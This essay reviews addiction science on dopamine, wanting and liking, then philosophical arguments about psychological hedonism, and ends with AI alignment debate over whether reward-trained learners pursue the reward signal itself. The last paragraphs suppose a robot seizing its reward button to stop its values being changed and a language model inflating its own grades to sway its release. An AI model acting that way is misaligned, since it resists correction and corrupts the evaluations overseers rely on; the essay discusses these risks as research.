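In the DOMINION study, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for four such problems. They found compulsive buying in 5.7 per cent, problem gambling in 5.0 per cent, binge eating in 4.3 per cent and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5 per cent. At least one of the four affected 17.1 per cent of patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of the rest. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent develop strong new urges. The gap may be partly because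 a one-time survey misses urges that have already passed, and because a strong urge is not always a disorder.

Doctors did not assign the agonists at random, so the patients who took them may have differed in other ways. But the urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose, which is hard to explain unless the drug causes them. This is strong evidence that stimulating dopamine receptors can increase wanting in people, but weaker evidence for *lasting* sensitization, which might be expected to keep the urges going after patients stop taking the drug.

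Other patients become compulsive about the medicine itself. They take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribe, and sometimes visit several neurologists to get it. Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned a small group of these patients in 2006 and found that levodopa released more dopamine in their ventral striatum than it did in other Parkinson's patients. The more it released, the more the patients said they wanted the drug, but the release was not related to how much they said they liked it. Early reports had suggested that these patients craved levodopa only when it was wearing off. According to Robinson and Berridge, later reports indicate that the craving continues after a dose and can grow, which is hard to explain as a wish for relief.

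In a group this small, the lack of a link with liking could easily be due to chance. The patients were also scanned after they had begun to overuse the medicine, so the scans can't show whether the stronger dopamine response was a cause or a result of the overuse.

### Whether the pleasure fades

Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) tested whether people will work for a drug they cannot feel. Five former heroin users could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. The injection contained morphine in some weeks and a placebo in others. The volunteers stopped working for the placebo but kept working for the lowest dose of morphine, although they reported no more effect from it than from the placebo.

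This agrees with the earlier experiment on very weak cocaine. People will work for a drug even when they cannot report any pleasure from it. But the drug may still have produced liking, since Berridge himself thinks liking can occur without being felt.

Comparisons between doses that people *can* feel don't have this problem. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment by Sandra Comer and colleagues in which heroin users worked equally hard for heroin taken through the nose or into a vein, although they rated the highs very differently. But in another of their examples, pergolide made Haney's cocaine users want cocaine more and like it less without changing how much they took. The weaker high did not reduce their use, but the greater wanting (at least as they rated it) did not increase it either.

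Andrea King and colleagues gave alcohol to young drinkers in a Chicago laboratory at the start of a study and again five and ten years later. Those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more over the decade, while their liking for it stayed high. The study tested the common belief that drugs stop being enjoyable as addiction develops, a decline that *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes as part of incentive-sensitization theory.

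Robinson and Berridge say that this result supports their theory, which requires only that wanting grows faster than liking. They take some of the blame for the misunderstanding that liking must fall, since a figure in their 1993 article showed it falling. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who thought that drug pleasure fades, though they wrote in the same article that there was little evidence for this.

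King's result separates the growth of wanting from any growth of liking. It also leaves a large role for pleasure, because the people who went on to develop a disorder had liked alcohol more than others from the beginning, and people who greatly enjoy drinking have an ordinary reason to drink. The study also relied on ratings of conscious desire, so the growing want could be a cognitive desire rather than the pull Robinson and Berridge describe.

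### Mice that put up with shocks

Addicted people keep using a drug despite the harm it does them. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, tested whether dopamine alone could make mice behave like this. When a mouse pressed a lever, a light flashed, and five seconds later a laser made dopamine neurons in its ventral tegmental area fire in bursts. The delay imitated the time an injected drug takes to act. Over twelve days, the mice learned to collect the daily maximum of 80 stimulations in less than an hour. Mice injected with cocaine beforehand took far fewer, as if the cocaine had already supplied some of what they were pressing for.

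Every third stimulation then came with a mild electric shock to the feet. By the end of four sessions, 23 of the 34 mice (68 per cent) were still taking nearly as many stimulations as before, ten had almost stopped, and one fell in between. When other mice worked for cocaine under the same rule, 5 of 22 persisted. None of 13 mice persisted for sugar, but this is limited evidence of a difference between the rewards, because these mice were not hungry and Pascoli and colleagues had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar.

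Later studies found the same split. Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) reports that 60 per cent of the mice persisted in the group's next laser study. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* reports that 8 of 35 mice persisted for cocaine, the same 23 per cent as in 2015. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* also reports both kinds of mouse with laser stimulation.

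The evidence suggests that the persistent mice did not want the stimulation more than the others did. Before the shocks began, Pascoli and colleagues raised the number of presses needed for each stimulation until the mice gave up, and the two groups gave up at about the same point. The persistent mice were also no less sensitive to pain. By the end of training, however, they pressed more during the five seconds before the laser came on, when pressing achieved nothing, which Pascoli and colleagues regard as a sign of impulsiveness.

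The persistent mice also had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in making decisions. When Pascoli and colleagues used a drug to quiet this region in another sixteen mice, only five persisted through the shocks. Fourteen of the sixteen persisted when tested later without the drug, though the drug always came first, so the mice may also have grown used to the shocks. In the 2018 study, strengthening the connection from this region to the dorsal striatum made mice that had given up become compulsive. Weakening the connection had the opposite effect.

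These experiments show that strong bursts of dopamine are enough to make some animals persist despite punishment. They do not support the idea that these animals have the most sensitized wanting. How an animal's brain weighs a punishment seems to matter at least as much. Robinson and Berridge have long accepted that poor control by the frontal cortex contributes to addiction, but they maintain that excessive wanting is the main source of the urges that need controlling.

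### Relief from withdrawal

Richard Solomon and John Corbit set out the standard form of the main rival theory in 1974. It holds that a drug starts a pleasant process, and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that pulls mood back towards normal. With repeated use, the unpleasant process grows and lasts longer while the pleasant one stays the same.

Suppose the drug adds 10 units of pleasure and the brain at first takes away 2, so the user feels 8 units better than normal. After a year of heavy use, the brain takes away 9. The drug now leaves her only 1 unit above normal, and when it wears off she drops to 9 below. She takes the next dose mainly to relieve that low. George Koob and colleagues have since connected the unpleasant process with stress chemicals in the amygdala, including corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF).

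The best evidence for this theory is that withdrawal from heroin or alcohol can be terrible and people take the drug to end it. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but they point out that some antidepressants also cause withdrawal and nobody takes those compulsively. In a related experiment, rats learned to press a lever to inject themselves with heroin, then stopped because the heroin no longer came. A small free dose of heroin got them pressing again more effectively than a drug that brought on withdrawal.

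Reuven Dar and colleagues studied craving in flight attendants who smoked. Towards the end of a short flight, the attendants craved a cigarette much more than they did after the same number of hours on a long flight. Their craving depended more on how soon they could smoke than on how long they had gone without smoking.

Koob's stress chemicals may not always signal distress either. In the earlier experiments, laser stimulation of CRF neurons made rats pursue cocaine more, and many of the rats worked for the laser alone, which they probably would not have done if it had felt bad. Seeking relief explains why a heroin user needs a dose every morning much better than why she relapses after a year without one.

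### Habit

In the best-known habit theory, Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins propose that drug use begins as a goal-directed action and, in people who become addicted, turns into a habit that continues regardless of the drug's current value. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* points out that this theory and incentive-sensitization theory both start from drugs' effects on the same dopamine system. They differ on what that system does and where in the brain the lasting change occurs. Evidence from rats supports the habit theory. Rats with long experience of a drug sometimes keep working for it after it has been devalued, and control of their behaviour shifts to the part of the striatum most involved in habits.

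Robinson and Berridge retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie that shows both the appeal and the limits of the habit theory of addiction. Guthrie was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had finished the apple and lit up without noticing. Lighting up was a habit but not a compulsion, because he would presumably have stopped if he had been paying attention. Everitt and Robbins say that addictive habits have an added "must do" quality. Robinson and Berridge reply that this quality sounds like intense wanting, in which case wanting explains the compulsion.

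Addicted people also have to find money, a dealer and somewhere to use the drug, often in a different way each day. Bryan Singer, Terry Robinson and colleagues imitated this in 2018 by making rats solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine. The rats had no fixed sequence of actions that could become a habit, yet some still came to seek cocaine despite punishment. Habit probably explains many of the cigarettes people smoke, but it can't be necessary for addiction.

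### Choosing a drug in distress

Lee Hogarth accepts that people seek drugs flexibly and takes this to mean that drug use is a choice. On his theory, addicted people place a high value on the drug, and distress raises that value further. The distress can come from withdrawal, but also from loneliness, depression or a bad day at work.

His evidence comes mostly from choice experiments. A smoker, for example, learns that one key earns cigarettes and another earns chocolate. The experimenters then let her smoke as much as she wants, or show her health warnings, and test her choices without delivering either reward. If smoking were a habit, she should keep choosing cigarettes as often, but smokers choose them less, and heavily dependent smokers adjust about as well as light ones. People also choose drugs more often when experimenters make them sad with gloomy statements and music. The increase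 is larger in people who are depressed or who say they drink or smoke to cope.

This is better evidence against habit than against sensitized wanting. Robinson and Berridge also expect stress to increase drug seeking, because it makes dopamine systems react more strongly to cues, so both theories predict the effect of the gloomy music. The theories differ over what happens without distress. Robinson and Berridge cite reports that happy events such as a promotion or a lottery win can lead to relapse. If this is common, distress cannot be the whole explanation. But a few minutes of sad music causes much milder distress than the misery in which some people use drugs, so the laboratory effect may understate Hogarth's case.

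### Pickard and the rat alone in its cage

The philosopher Hanna Pickard doubts that addiction has a single explanation. In her recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, she argues that people keep using drugs for different reasons, even when this plainly works against their own good. Some want to escape misery, and some hate themselves and accept or even seek the harm. Others see themselves as addicts and do not know who they would be without the drug, and still others do not admit to themselves what it is doing to them. Her explanations also include cravings and changes in the brain, but these do not account for every case.

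The best evidence for a view like this is that drug use depends heavily on what else is available, which it should not if the urge to use were irresistible. Serge Ahmed's group let rats choose between cocaine and sweetened water, and the great majority chose the water. Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats would give up methamphetamine or heroin for time with another rat. In some treatment programmes, people stay off cocaine in exchange for vouchers of modest value.

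In Robinson and Berridge's account, the urge is compulsive but not irresistible. A person can resist it many times but eventually gives in. Suppose a man in recovery has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge. If he meets 200 strong cues in a year, the chance that he resists every time is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. He would probably relapse within the year, even though he could truthfully say that he had a choice each time.

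Pickard could therefore accept sensitization as the right explanation for some people. The weakness of her pluralism is that it rules out very little. To test it, researchers would have to identify in advance which people use drugs out of self-hatred, for example, and show that they respond to different treatments than people who mainly feel cravings.

### What an addicted person is after

The theories differ on what an addicted person pursues and on why someone who has never taken the drug doesn't crave it.

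| Theory | What the person pursues | Why someone who has never taken the drug does not crave it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | The high | She has no high to remember |
| Withdrawal relief | The end of withdrawal | She has no withdrawal to end |
| Habit | Nothing; the situation triggers the action | She has never practised it |
| Hogarth | The drug, especially as relief from distress | She has not learned what it does for her |
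| Incentive sensitization | The drug, its cues and perhaps the act of taking it | Nothing has made its cues attractive to her |
| Pickard | Different things for different people | The reasons vary |

None of these answers is the dopamine signal. David Redish's 2004 theory gives the signal the largest role. He suggested that a drug, like the laser in the earlier calculation, produces a positive prediction error that expectation cannot cancel, so each dose raises the stored value of taking it. Even in this theory, the signal is only the means of learning, and taking the drug is what gains value. The theory also predicts that blocking will fail with cocaine, because the error never reaches 0. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking worked normally.

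Pascoli's mice are the best candidates for animals that pursue the dopamine signal, because the laser gave them nothing else. Yet even they learned to pursue more than the signal, since a month after their last session they pressed the lever vigorously when it produced only the flashing light. Covey and Cheer found that a cue for this kind of stimulation comes to trigger dopamine release itself, so the light may both attract a mouse and give it a small burst of dopamine.

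Parkinson's patients are stronger evidence against the idea that people seek the dopamine signal itself. A patient whose medicine stimulates his dopamine receptors could get more of that stimulation by taking more pills, and a minority do. Others with medication-induced urges go to the casino or the shops, so increased dopamine activity makes them pursue things in the world. A slot machine produces sharp bursts of dopamine and a pill does not, so these patients could be seeking the bursts without knowing what they are, but nothing in their behaviour suggests this rather than a desire to gamble.

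Jed Rose and colleagues came close to the choice test when they offered smokers both puffs from cigarettes with almost no nicotine and nicotine injected into a vein. The smokers preferred the smoke. In that session, at least, they chose a learned object over the drug that had presumably made it attractive. This does not show that the drug itself never matters, because the smoke might also have become pleasurable in its own right, and a heroin user would probably not settle for injections of salt water for long.

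Robinson and Berridge suggest that wanting can attach to actions as well as things, so that a person feels an urge to light the cigarette or prepare the needle. They also mention cocaine users who "chase ghosts", picking up pebbles that look like pieces of the drug. A pebble gives no high or relief, and the user may know that it is a pebble. This is hard to explain unless the look of the drug has become attractive by itself.

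Many people still seek the high or relief. King's drinkers enjoyed alcohol and may have drunk for that reason, and a man who drinks at seven in the morning to stop his hands from shaking is seeking relief. If she isn't in withdrawal or smoking just from habit, the woman who gets little out of her cigarette and will light another tomorrow is a better example of sensitized wanting, because she is pursuing the cigarette itself.

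### People who have never taken the drug

People who have never taken heroin don't crave it, even though most adults have heard that it feels extraordinarily good and many know that drugs act on dopamine. Some may decide to try it out of curiosity, but that is a cognitive desire, and the sight of a syringe doesn't hold their attention. Fear of addiction explains why they stay away from the drug, but not why they don't crave it, because people in recovery have even more reason to fear heroin and still crave it.

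The prediction-error rule explains why reading about heroin does not make people want it. A stored value changes only when a signal arrives, and reading about heroin does not produce the signal that heroin does, so the syringe's value stays the same. If people were drawn to whatever they believed would bring them the most pleasure, or the largest signal, then believing this about heroin should be enough to make it attractive.

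The missing craving counts against the view that people want pleasure or the signal as such and are attracted to whatever they think will provide it, but not against the view that people pursue a high they remember. Balleine's rats had to taste a food while hungry before hunger made them work harder for it, and a person may likewise need to feel a pleasure before the prospect of it motivates her much. As the table shows, most of the rival theories explain the missing craving about equally well, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another.

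People who were given a drug without knowing it are more informative. The sociologist Alfred Lindesmith interviewed opiate users in the 1930s and collected cases of patients who had received morphine in hospital without being told. When the doses stopped, these patients felt ill but did not crave morphine, because they did not know that its absence was making them ill. Some users told him that their craving began only once they understood what would make them feel better.

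Lindesmith concluded that people become addicted by knowingly using a drug to relieve withdrawal, which most directly supports the relief theory. His evidence is weak on its own because it consists of memories and case histories. But it is also what we would expect if craving needs an object. The brains of patients given morphine in hospital received the drug and whatever signal it produced, but could connect that signal only with a hospital bed and a nurse.

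## Whether people ultimately desire pleasure: the philosophical arguments

*Psychological hedonists* think that pleasure, which they take to include avoiding pain, is the only thing anyone desires for its own sake. On this view, a smoker wants her cigarette only because she expects it to please her or to stop her feeling bad. This conflicts with several theories of addiction, which allow that a person can pursue a drug whether or not she expects to enjoy it.

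Philosophers call a desire *instrumental* if a person has it only because she thinks satisfying it will help her satisfy another desire, and *ultimate* otherwise. A man may want the bus to come only because he wants to get home. According to the hedonist, every chain of instrumental desires ends in a desire for pleasure. Jeremy Bentham wrote that nature had put mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure", and he meant both that pleasure moves us and that only pleasure is worth having. The entry *Hedonism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates these two claims. The first, psychological hedonism, is an empirical claim, so evidence can count against it.

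### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, gave the best-known argument against psychological hedonism in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons*, published in the 1720s. He argued that nobody would enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone without an appetite for the food. Tilley (2018), in *Butler’s Stone*, reconstructs the argument as a premise and a conclusion:

1. Some external things please us because we already wanted them and now have them, and they could not please us otherwise.
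2. Therefore we sometimes desire external things themselves, and not just the pleasure they bring.

An "external thing" here is anything except one's own pleasure, so even sleep counts. The premise claims both that the earlier desire is necessary for the pleasure and that satisfying it produces the pleasure. Tilley limits the premise to *some* things because a cool breeze can please someone who had not wanted one.

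Food is a poor example, because rats that had lost almost all their dopamine still liked sugar even though they would not seek food. Hunger makes food more pleasant, but this doesn't help Butler, because a bodily need is not yet a desire. His premise is more plausible for pleasures such as seeing one's team win, which gives no pleasure to people who don't care about the team.

Elliott Sober accepts the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the conclusion refutes hedonism. According to Sober (1992), Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism concerns why they want it. Sober later repeated the objection with the biologist David Sloan Wilson in their book *Unto Others*. Suppose a man moves to a new town and comes to want the local football team to win because he expects to enjoy following it. When it wins he is delighted, and he would not have been if he hadn't wanted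 it to win. Butler's premise is true of this man, yet his desire came from an earlier expectation of pleasure.

The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if helping someone gratifies me only when I want to help, then I have no prospect of gratification until I have that desire, so the prospect can't have produced it. Tilley judges this argument unsound too, and there is an easy counterexample. A woman who has just had lunch can look forward to enjoying dinner before she has the appetite that the enjoyment depends on, because she knows that a long walk beforehand will make her hungry.

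Tilley thinks Butler's argument is still useful against a tempting inference to hedonism, in which people notice that they are pleased when they get what they want and conclude that they wanted it for the pleasure. If the pleasure came from satisfying a desire for the thing, they would have felt it whether or not pleasure was their aim.

### What a desire is for and what keeps it going

In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) distinguishes two forms of hedonism. *Inferential hedonism*, the traditional view, holds that people want things other than pleasure only because they believe those things will bring them pleasure. *Reinforcement hedonism* holds that people can want anything for its own sake, but that such a desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure, whatever the person believes.

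According to inferential hedonists, a mother who wants her son to do well ultimately wants her own happiness. According to reinforcement hedonists, she may want his success for itself, but she would stop wanting it if it never gave her any pleasure. Garson includes the pleasure of imagining getting what one wants, so a monk can desire sex all his life without ever having it. Reinforcement hedonism is therefore a theory of how desires survive, and it doesn't conflict with Butler's conclusion.

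Garson supports it with Dickinson's idea that animals learn what an outcome is worth to them from the pleasure of consuming it. He also says it would be undermined if dopamine caused both pleasure and reinforcement but the pleasure did not itself contribute to the reinforcement, because pleasure would then not be what keeps desires going. In 2016 he thought the evidence was inconclusive.

The results on dopamine now seem to count against the claim that *only* pleasure strengthens desires. Steinberg's rats learned from dopamine stimulation, which probably did not increase their liking, and Lamb's former heroin users worked for morphine that they could not tell from a placebo. A reinforcement hedonist could say that the experimenters missed some pleasure in both cases, but that makes the theory hard to test. Pleasure is more likely one of several things that strengthen a desire.

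Garson endorses Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument against inferential hedonism. Natural selection could have led parents to care for their children by making them want their children's welfare for its own sake, or by making them want only pleasure and find childcare pleasant. Sober and Wilson argue that the first design was just as available to evolution and used no more energy. They also argue that it would have produced better parents, because a parent who wanted only pleasure would neglect the child whenever childcare stopped being pleasant or something more enjoyable came along.

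This argument makes hedonism less likely, but it can't show which design evolution produced. Rats evolved incentive learning, which doesn't look like the most reliable design either.

### Morillo's reward event

The philosopher Carolyn Morillo used brain research to reach a conclusion close to traditional hedonism. In "The Reward Event and Motivation" (1990), she proposed that we desire an event in our own brains for itself, and that we desire food, company and everything else as causes of this *reward event*.

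Self-stimulation gives the theory its best support. A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain gets no food, mate or anything else its body needs, so there seems to be nothing else it could want the stimulation for. Dopamine blockers also make rats work less for both food and stimulation. The simplest explanation is that rats work for the same internal event in both cases, and that food is one way to get it.

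One advantage of the theory is that it explains how people can come to desire things as different as chess, salt and applause, since anything that triggers the reward event can become desirable. It also doesn't require people to know that they are after reward events, just as a thirsty man need not know anything about the concentration of salt in his blood. Morillo can also use Sober's reply to Butler, agreeing that people desire external things but holding that the reward event explains why.

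But even if all desires share a mechanism, they may not share a goal. Aspirin can relieve a headache only by blocking an enzyme, but people who take it want the pain to stop and don't care about the enzyme. Similarly, every desire might depend on the reward signal without being a desire *for* the signal. Self-stimulation shows what a rat will work for once it has had the current, not what it wanted beforehand. The Parkinson's patients who took up gambling are also evidence against Morillo's view.

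The separation of wanting from liking causes a further problem for Morillo's theory. In 1990 it was natural to assume that rats work for, and learn from, the same event that people enjoy. If these events are different, the theory has to choose between them. If the reward event is the dopamine burst, self-stimulation is good evidence that animals can seek it, but the burst is not pleasure, and it is harder to believe that people want it above everything else. If the reward event is liking, it is easier to see why anyone would want it for itself, but self-stimulation is much weaker evidence that animals can seek it, because the current that made Berridge and Valenstein's rats eat did not make them like sugar more.

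### Schroeder's reward theory

Timothy Schroeder drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same area of neuroscience. The title of his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) refers to desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward. He argues that the connection with reward is the essential one.

Action is not enough to define desire, because habits and intentions also make people act. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it, and it seems wrong to say that he *wants* the radios on. Schroeder rejects defining desire by pleasure, partly because mild depression seems to reduce people's pleasure more than their desires. A depressed father may get little joy from his children and still want them to be happy.

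On Schroeder's theory, to desire something is to have a brain that treats it as a reward for the purposes of learning. Pober illustrates this with an example from a later book by Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly. Juan, who is learning to dance, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, then he desired the smile, or something it stood for, such as her approval. His desire for her approval is the lasting arrangement in his brain that makes the thought or perception of it produce the signal, not the signal itself, so he can have the desire while asleep.

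Morillo and Schroeder both give the reward signal a central place, but they disagree about how it relates to desire. On Morillo's view, Juan wants approval because it causes a reward event. Schroeder instead treats the response of Juan's reward system as part of what it is for him to want approval. Pleasure then depends on desire, because it is a sense that one's desires are being satisfied better than expected.

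On Schroeder's theory, the signal in a self-stimulating rat does not by itself show that the rat desires anything, because the electrode produces it without the rat having to perceive or think of anything rewarding. The lever is not an ultimate object of desire either. Schroeder requires that such an object still be able to produce the signal when it no longer leads to anything else, and many rats stop pressing almost as soon as the current stops. The light that Burke's rats kept working for after the food associated with it had become disgusting is a better candidate.

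Schroeder's theory also has some odd results, and a reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects to its treatment of hunger. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder counts a desire for food as instrumental to an ultimate desire for bodily balance. A hungry child who reaches for a roll would then want it only as a means to something like steady blood sugar. The reviewer also doubts that pleasure always registers an improvement on what one expected, since people also enjoy relaxed moods and pleasures they fully expected.

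Pober accepts the general approach but thinks Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. In his example, Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea revolting, but she tries some at a dinner party to avoid offending her host and loves them. Her brain was evidently ready to treat frog legs as a reward, so Schroeder's theory seems to imply that she desired them before she tasted them. Pober therefore identifies desire with the reward the brain expects (V in the prediction-error rule), whereas Schroeder identifies it with the reward the brain registers when the thing arrives (r).

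This affects what we say about addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that addiction makes the brain expect too much reward from a drug without changing how rewarding the drug is when taken. Since they identify desires with how rewarding things are, rather than with how much reward the brain expects, they argue that addictive behaviour doesn't stem from a person's ultimate desires and that she may be less responsible for it. If Pober is right, an inflated expectation is an inflated desire, and this argument fails.

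The frog legs case favours Pober's view, but the salt experiment is harder for him to explain, because the rats rushed to a lever whose stored value was negative. Schroeder can say that the rats had desired sodium balance all along. Pober would have to count the salt's sudden new value as an expectation, which would make it less clear how an expectation differs from a desire.

### Wanting without expecting to enjoy

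Inferential hedonism predicts that people want something only if they expect pleasure or relief from it. In *Liking versus Wanting*, Peter Carruthers describes an apparent counterexample. He sometimes breaks up a day of writing with a few games of solitaire. He tells himself that this game is the last, loses it, and finds himself playing another. By then he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy the next game or even winning it, and he doesn't dread going back to work. Carruthers left the draft unrevised after a reviewer pointed out that it overlapped with a 2013 chapter by Richard Holton and Berridge.

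Carruthers thinks this kind of wanting is not a habit, at least in addiction, because people rarely get upset when they have to resist a habit. He adds that someone who usually injects a drug will snort it if that is the only way to take it, so she wants the drug and not just the familiar routine.

Carruthers proposes that people form goals in two ways. They can imagine their options and choose the one that feels best, as hedonists suppose, or a cue can create a goal directly because of what it has led to in the past. In the second case, a person may plan cleverly to get a drug without seeing anything good about taking it. Carruthers compares such a person to Balleine's rats, which would have found a food disgusting but kept working for it until they tasted it again.

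The comparison is weaker than it looks because those rats had not yet learned that the food was now disgusting, so they may still have expected to enjoy it. Balleine and colleagues also found evidence that the pull of a cue and the learned value of a goal depend on separate processes, whereas Carruthers treats them as one. His other evidence is an experiment in which a shape flashed too briefly to notice made people more likely to confuse one word task with another. This suggests that a cue can activate a goal unconsciously, but the volunteers already had the goal of following instructions, so it doesn't show that the cue gave them a new ultimate desire.

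A hedonist has a better reply to the case of the addicted person. Carruthers admits that she may expect relief from the urge, and relief from something unpleasant counts as pleasure. But on his account the urge is unpleasant because she already has a goal she hasn't achieved. Kames's argument works better here than it did for kindness. A person doesn't acquire an urge to get rid of it, so the prospect of relief can't explain how the urge began, though it could still explain why she acts on it.

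Garson sets a demanding standard for refuting inferential hedonism, which is to find a person who strongly wants something but expects *no* pleasure from it. He says that Parkinson's patients who crave more medicine than they enjoy are a problem for hedonism, but Berridge told him there did not appear to be a well-documented case of this complete separation. The cocaine user who picks up a pebble he knows is a pebble would be one if anyone could establish that he expects no pleasure from it at the time.

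However, hedonism can lose support without such a case. If people want things only for the pleasure they expect, their wanting should change with that expected pleasure, but in Wyvell and Berridge's drugged rats it apparently did not. Hedonism is therefore a poor account of incentive salience, though it is a more plausible account of cognitive desires.

### Pleasure in the thought

Some hedonists, such as the philosopher Moritz Schlick, hold that people are moved by how pleasant they now find the *thought* of an outcome, whether or not they expect to enjoy the outcome itself. A father who buys life insurance won't be alive to see his children spend the money. A traditional hedonist, who explains action by the pleasure a person expects, has to say that he is buying peace of mind for himself. Schlick can say that the father buys it because the thought of his children being safe pleases him.

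This version accounts well for unselfish desires. It also accounts for revenge, which Garson says a person can enjoy imagining while knowing that carrying it out would probably not be enjoyable. But it is no longer a claim about what people desire. *Pleasure* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Schlick, says that pleasure seems to attach motivation to ends that are pleasant to imagine "rather than to itself". On this version, the father wants his children to be safe, as Butler would have said.

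Schlick's view could also be proved false, which is a point in its favour. An addicted person who finds even the thought of the drug miserable and takes it anyway would be a counterexample, and so would Carruthers at his solitaire if he has described his own state of mind correctly. The traditional version is harder to refute. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, describes Sober and Wilson's complaint that psychologists cannot prove that altruism exists, because someone can always invent an inner benefit to explain a kind act. They can say that the father acts for peace of mind and, if he denies it, that he is avoiding guilt.

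Even if pleasure is directed at itself, hedonism doesn't necessarily follow. Barlassina, in *Valence*, argues that an experience is pleasant because it contains a command for more of itself. Eating a biscuit produces a command for more of the taste, and the eater takes another bite to satisfy it. But Barlassina thinks most of our motives to change things in the world don't depend on such experiences. For example, he can be hungry without feeling good or bad, and the hunger still moves him to eat.

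### The experience machine

In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone who plugged in would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to *do* certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

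If people desired only pleasure, they should agree to plug into the experience machine, since it offers more pleasure than real life. The offer tests hedonism much as the choice between a button and a drop of juice does, except that the machine supplies whole experiences and not just a reward signal. *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine* (Lemos, 2004) reports that Sober and Wilson think none of the traditional philosophical arguments against hedonism is any good. A hedonist can answer this one by saying that a person deciding whether to plug in may find the thought of abandoning her family horrible, and may refuse in order to escape that feeling, even though it would vanish once she was in the tank.

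People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now leave. When the story said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When it did not describe their real lives, only about half chose to leave, and the proportion was much the same when it said they were really rich artists in Monaco. If people simply cared about reality, far more of them should have chosen to leave.

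In another survey, published by Dan Weijers in 2014, most people turned down Nozick's original offer, but many gave reasons the story was supposed to rule out, such as worries about whether the machine would work properly. Weijers also asked what would be best from now on for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had enjoyed himself most while there. A small majority chose the machine. This version removes any attachment to one's own present life, but the question is about what would be good for someone, and people can desire things that are not good for them.

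These surveys show that refusing Nozick's offer is weaker evidence of a desire for reality than he assumed, but they don't show that hedonism is true. De Brigard's students who chose to stay in the machine may have done so because they were attached to the people they knew there, rather than because they wanted pleasure. Someone who keeps her present life despite believing another would be more pleasant also seems to want something besides pleasure, even if that is only familiarity. And because hedonism is a claim about everyone, hedonists must explain every case in which someone chose an unknown real life over a pleasant illusion. Some of these people may have expected real life to be more enjoyable. To rule this out, a survey would have to tell people that real life will be somewhat less pleasant and confirm that they believe it before they choose.

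## Arguments that a learner will pursue learned objects, and arguments that it will pursue reward

The debate over hedonism is about people, and AI alignment researchers have nearly the same debate about anything that learns from a reward signal. Some expect a learner to come to value the things that came with the signal while it was learning. Others expect it to value the signal itself, at least once it can work out where the signal comes from. Both groups cite humans as evidence.

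### Pizza after work

The best-known case for learned objects is *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). Turner calls a learner a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers the signal without the object to the object without the signal, so his question is the one that the choice test asks. He argues that training by reward will not usually produce such a learner, for roughly these reasons:

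1. A reward signal strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Most of those thoughts are about things in the world.
3. A thought about the signal gains strength only if the learner has that thought and acts on it.
4. Therefore the learner comes to value mainly things in the world.

In Turner's example, someone goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers a reward signal, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as that it would be fun to see his friends and that the pizza shop was nearby. It also strengthens the brain's command to lift the slice to his mouth. None of these was about a signal in his brain. If he had gone because he thought "eating pizza sure will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and he would have become a little more like someone who acts for the signal. Turner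 accepts that this is a path to wireheading, but he thinks it is only one of many ways for values to form, and that the easiest way to become a reward optimizer is to be acting for reward already.

Experiments that use lasers to activate dopamine neurons support the first premise. The second is plausible for people, who learn to like food and company years before they hear of dopamine, but it need not hold for every learner.

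Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people, so he replaces it with "cognition-updater". He describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Suppose the robot works out that pressing the button itself would strengthen its tendency to press the button. This gives it no reason to press the button unless it already wants to strengthen that tendency, and its training has only strengthened thoughts about trash.

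Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, points out that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values. To an onlooker, this would look much like wanting the signal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly warns that a language model might inflate its own grades to influence whether its developers release it, even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

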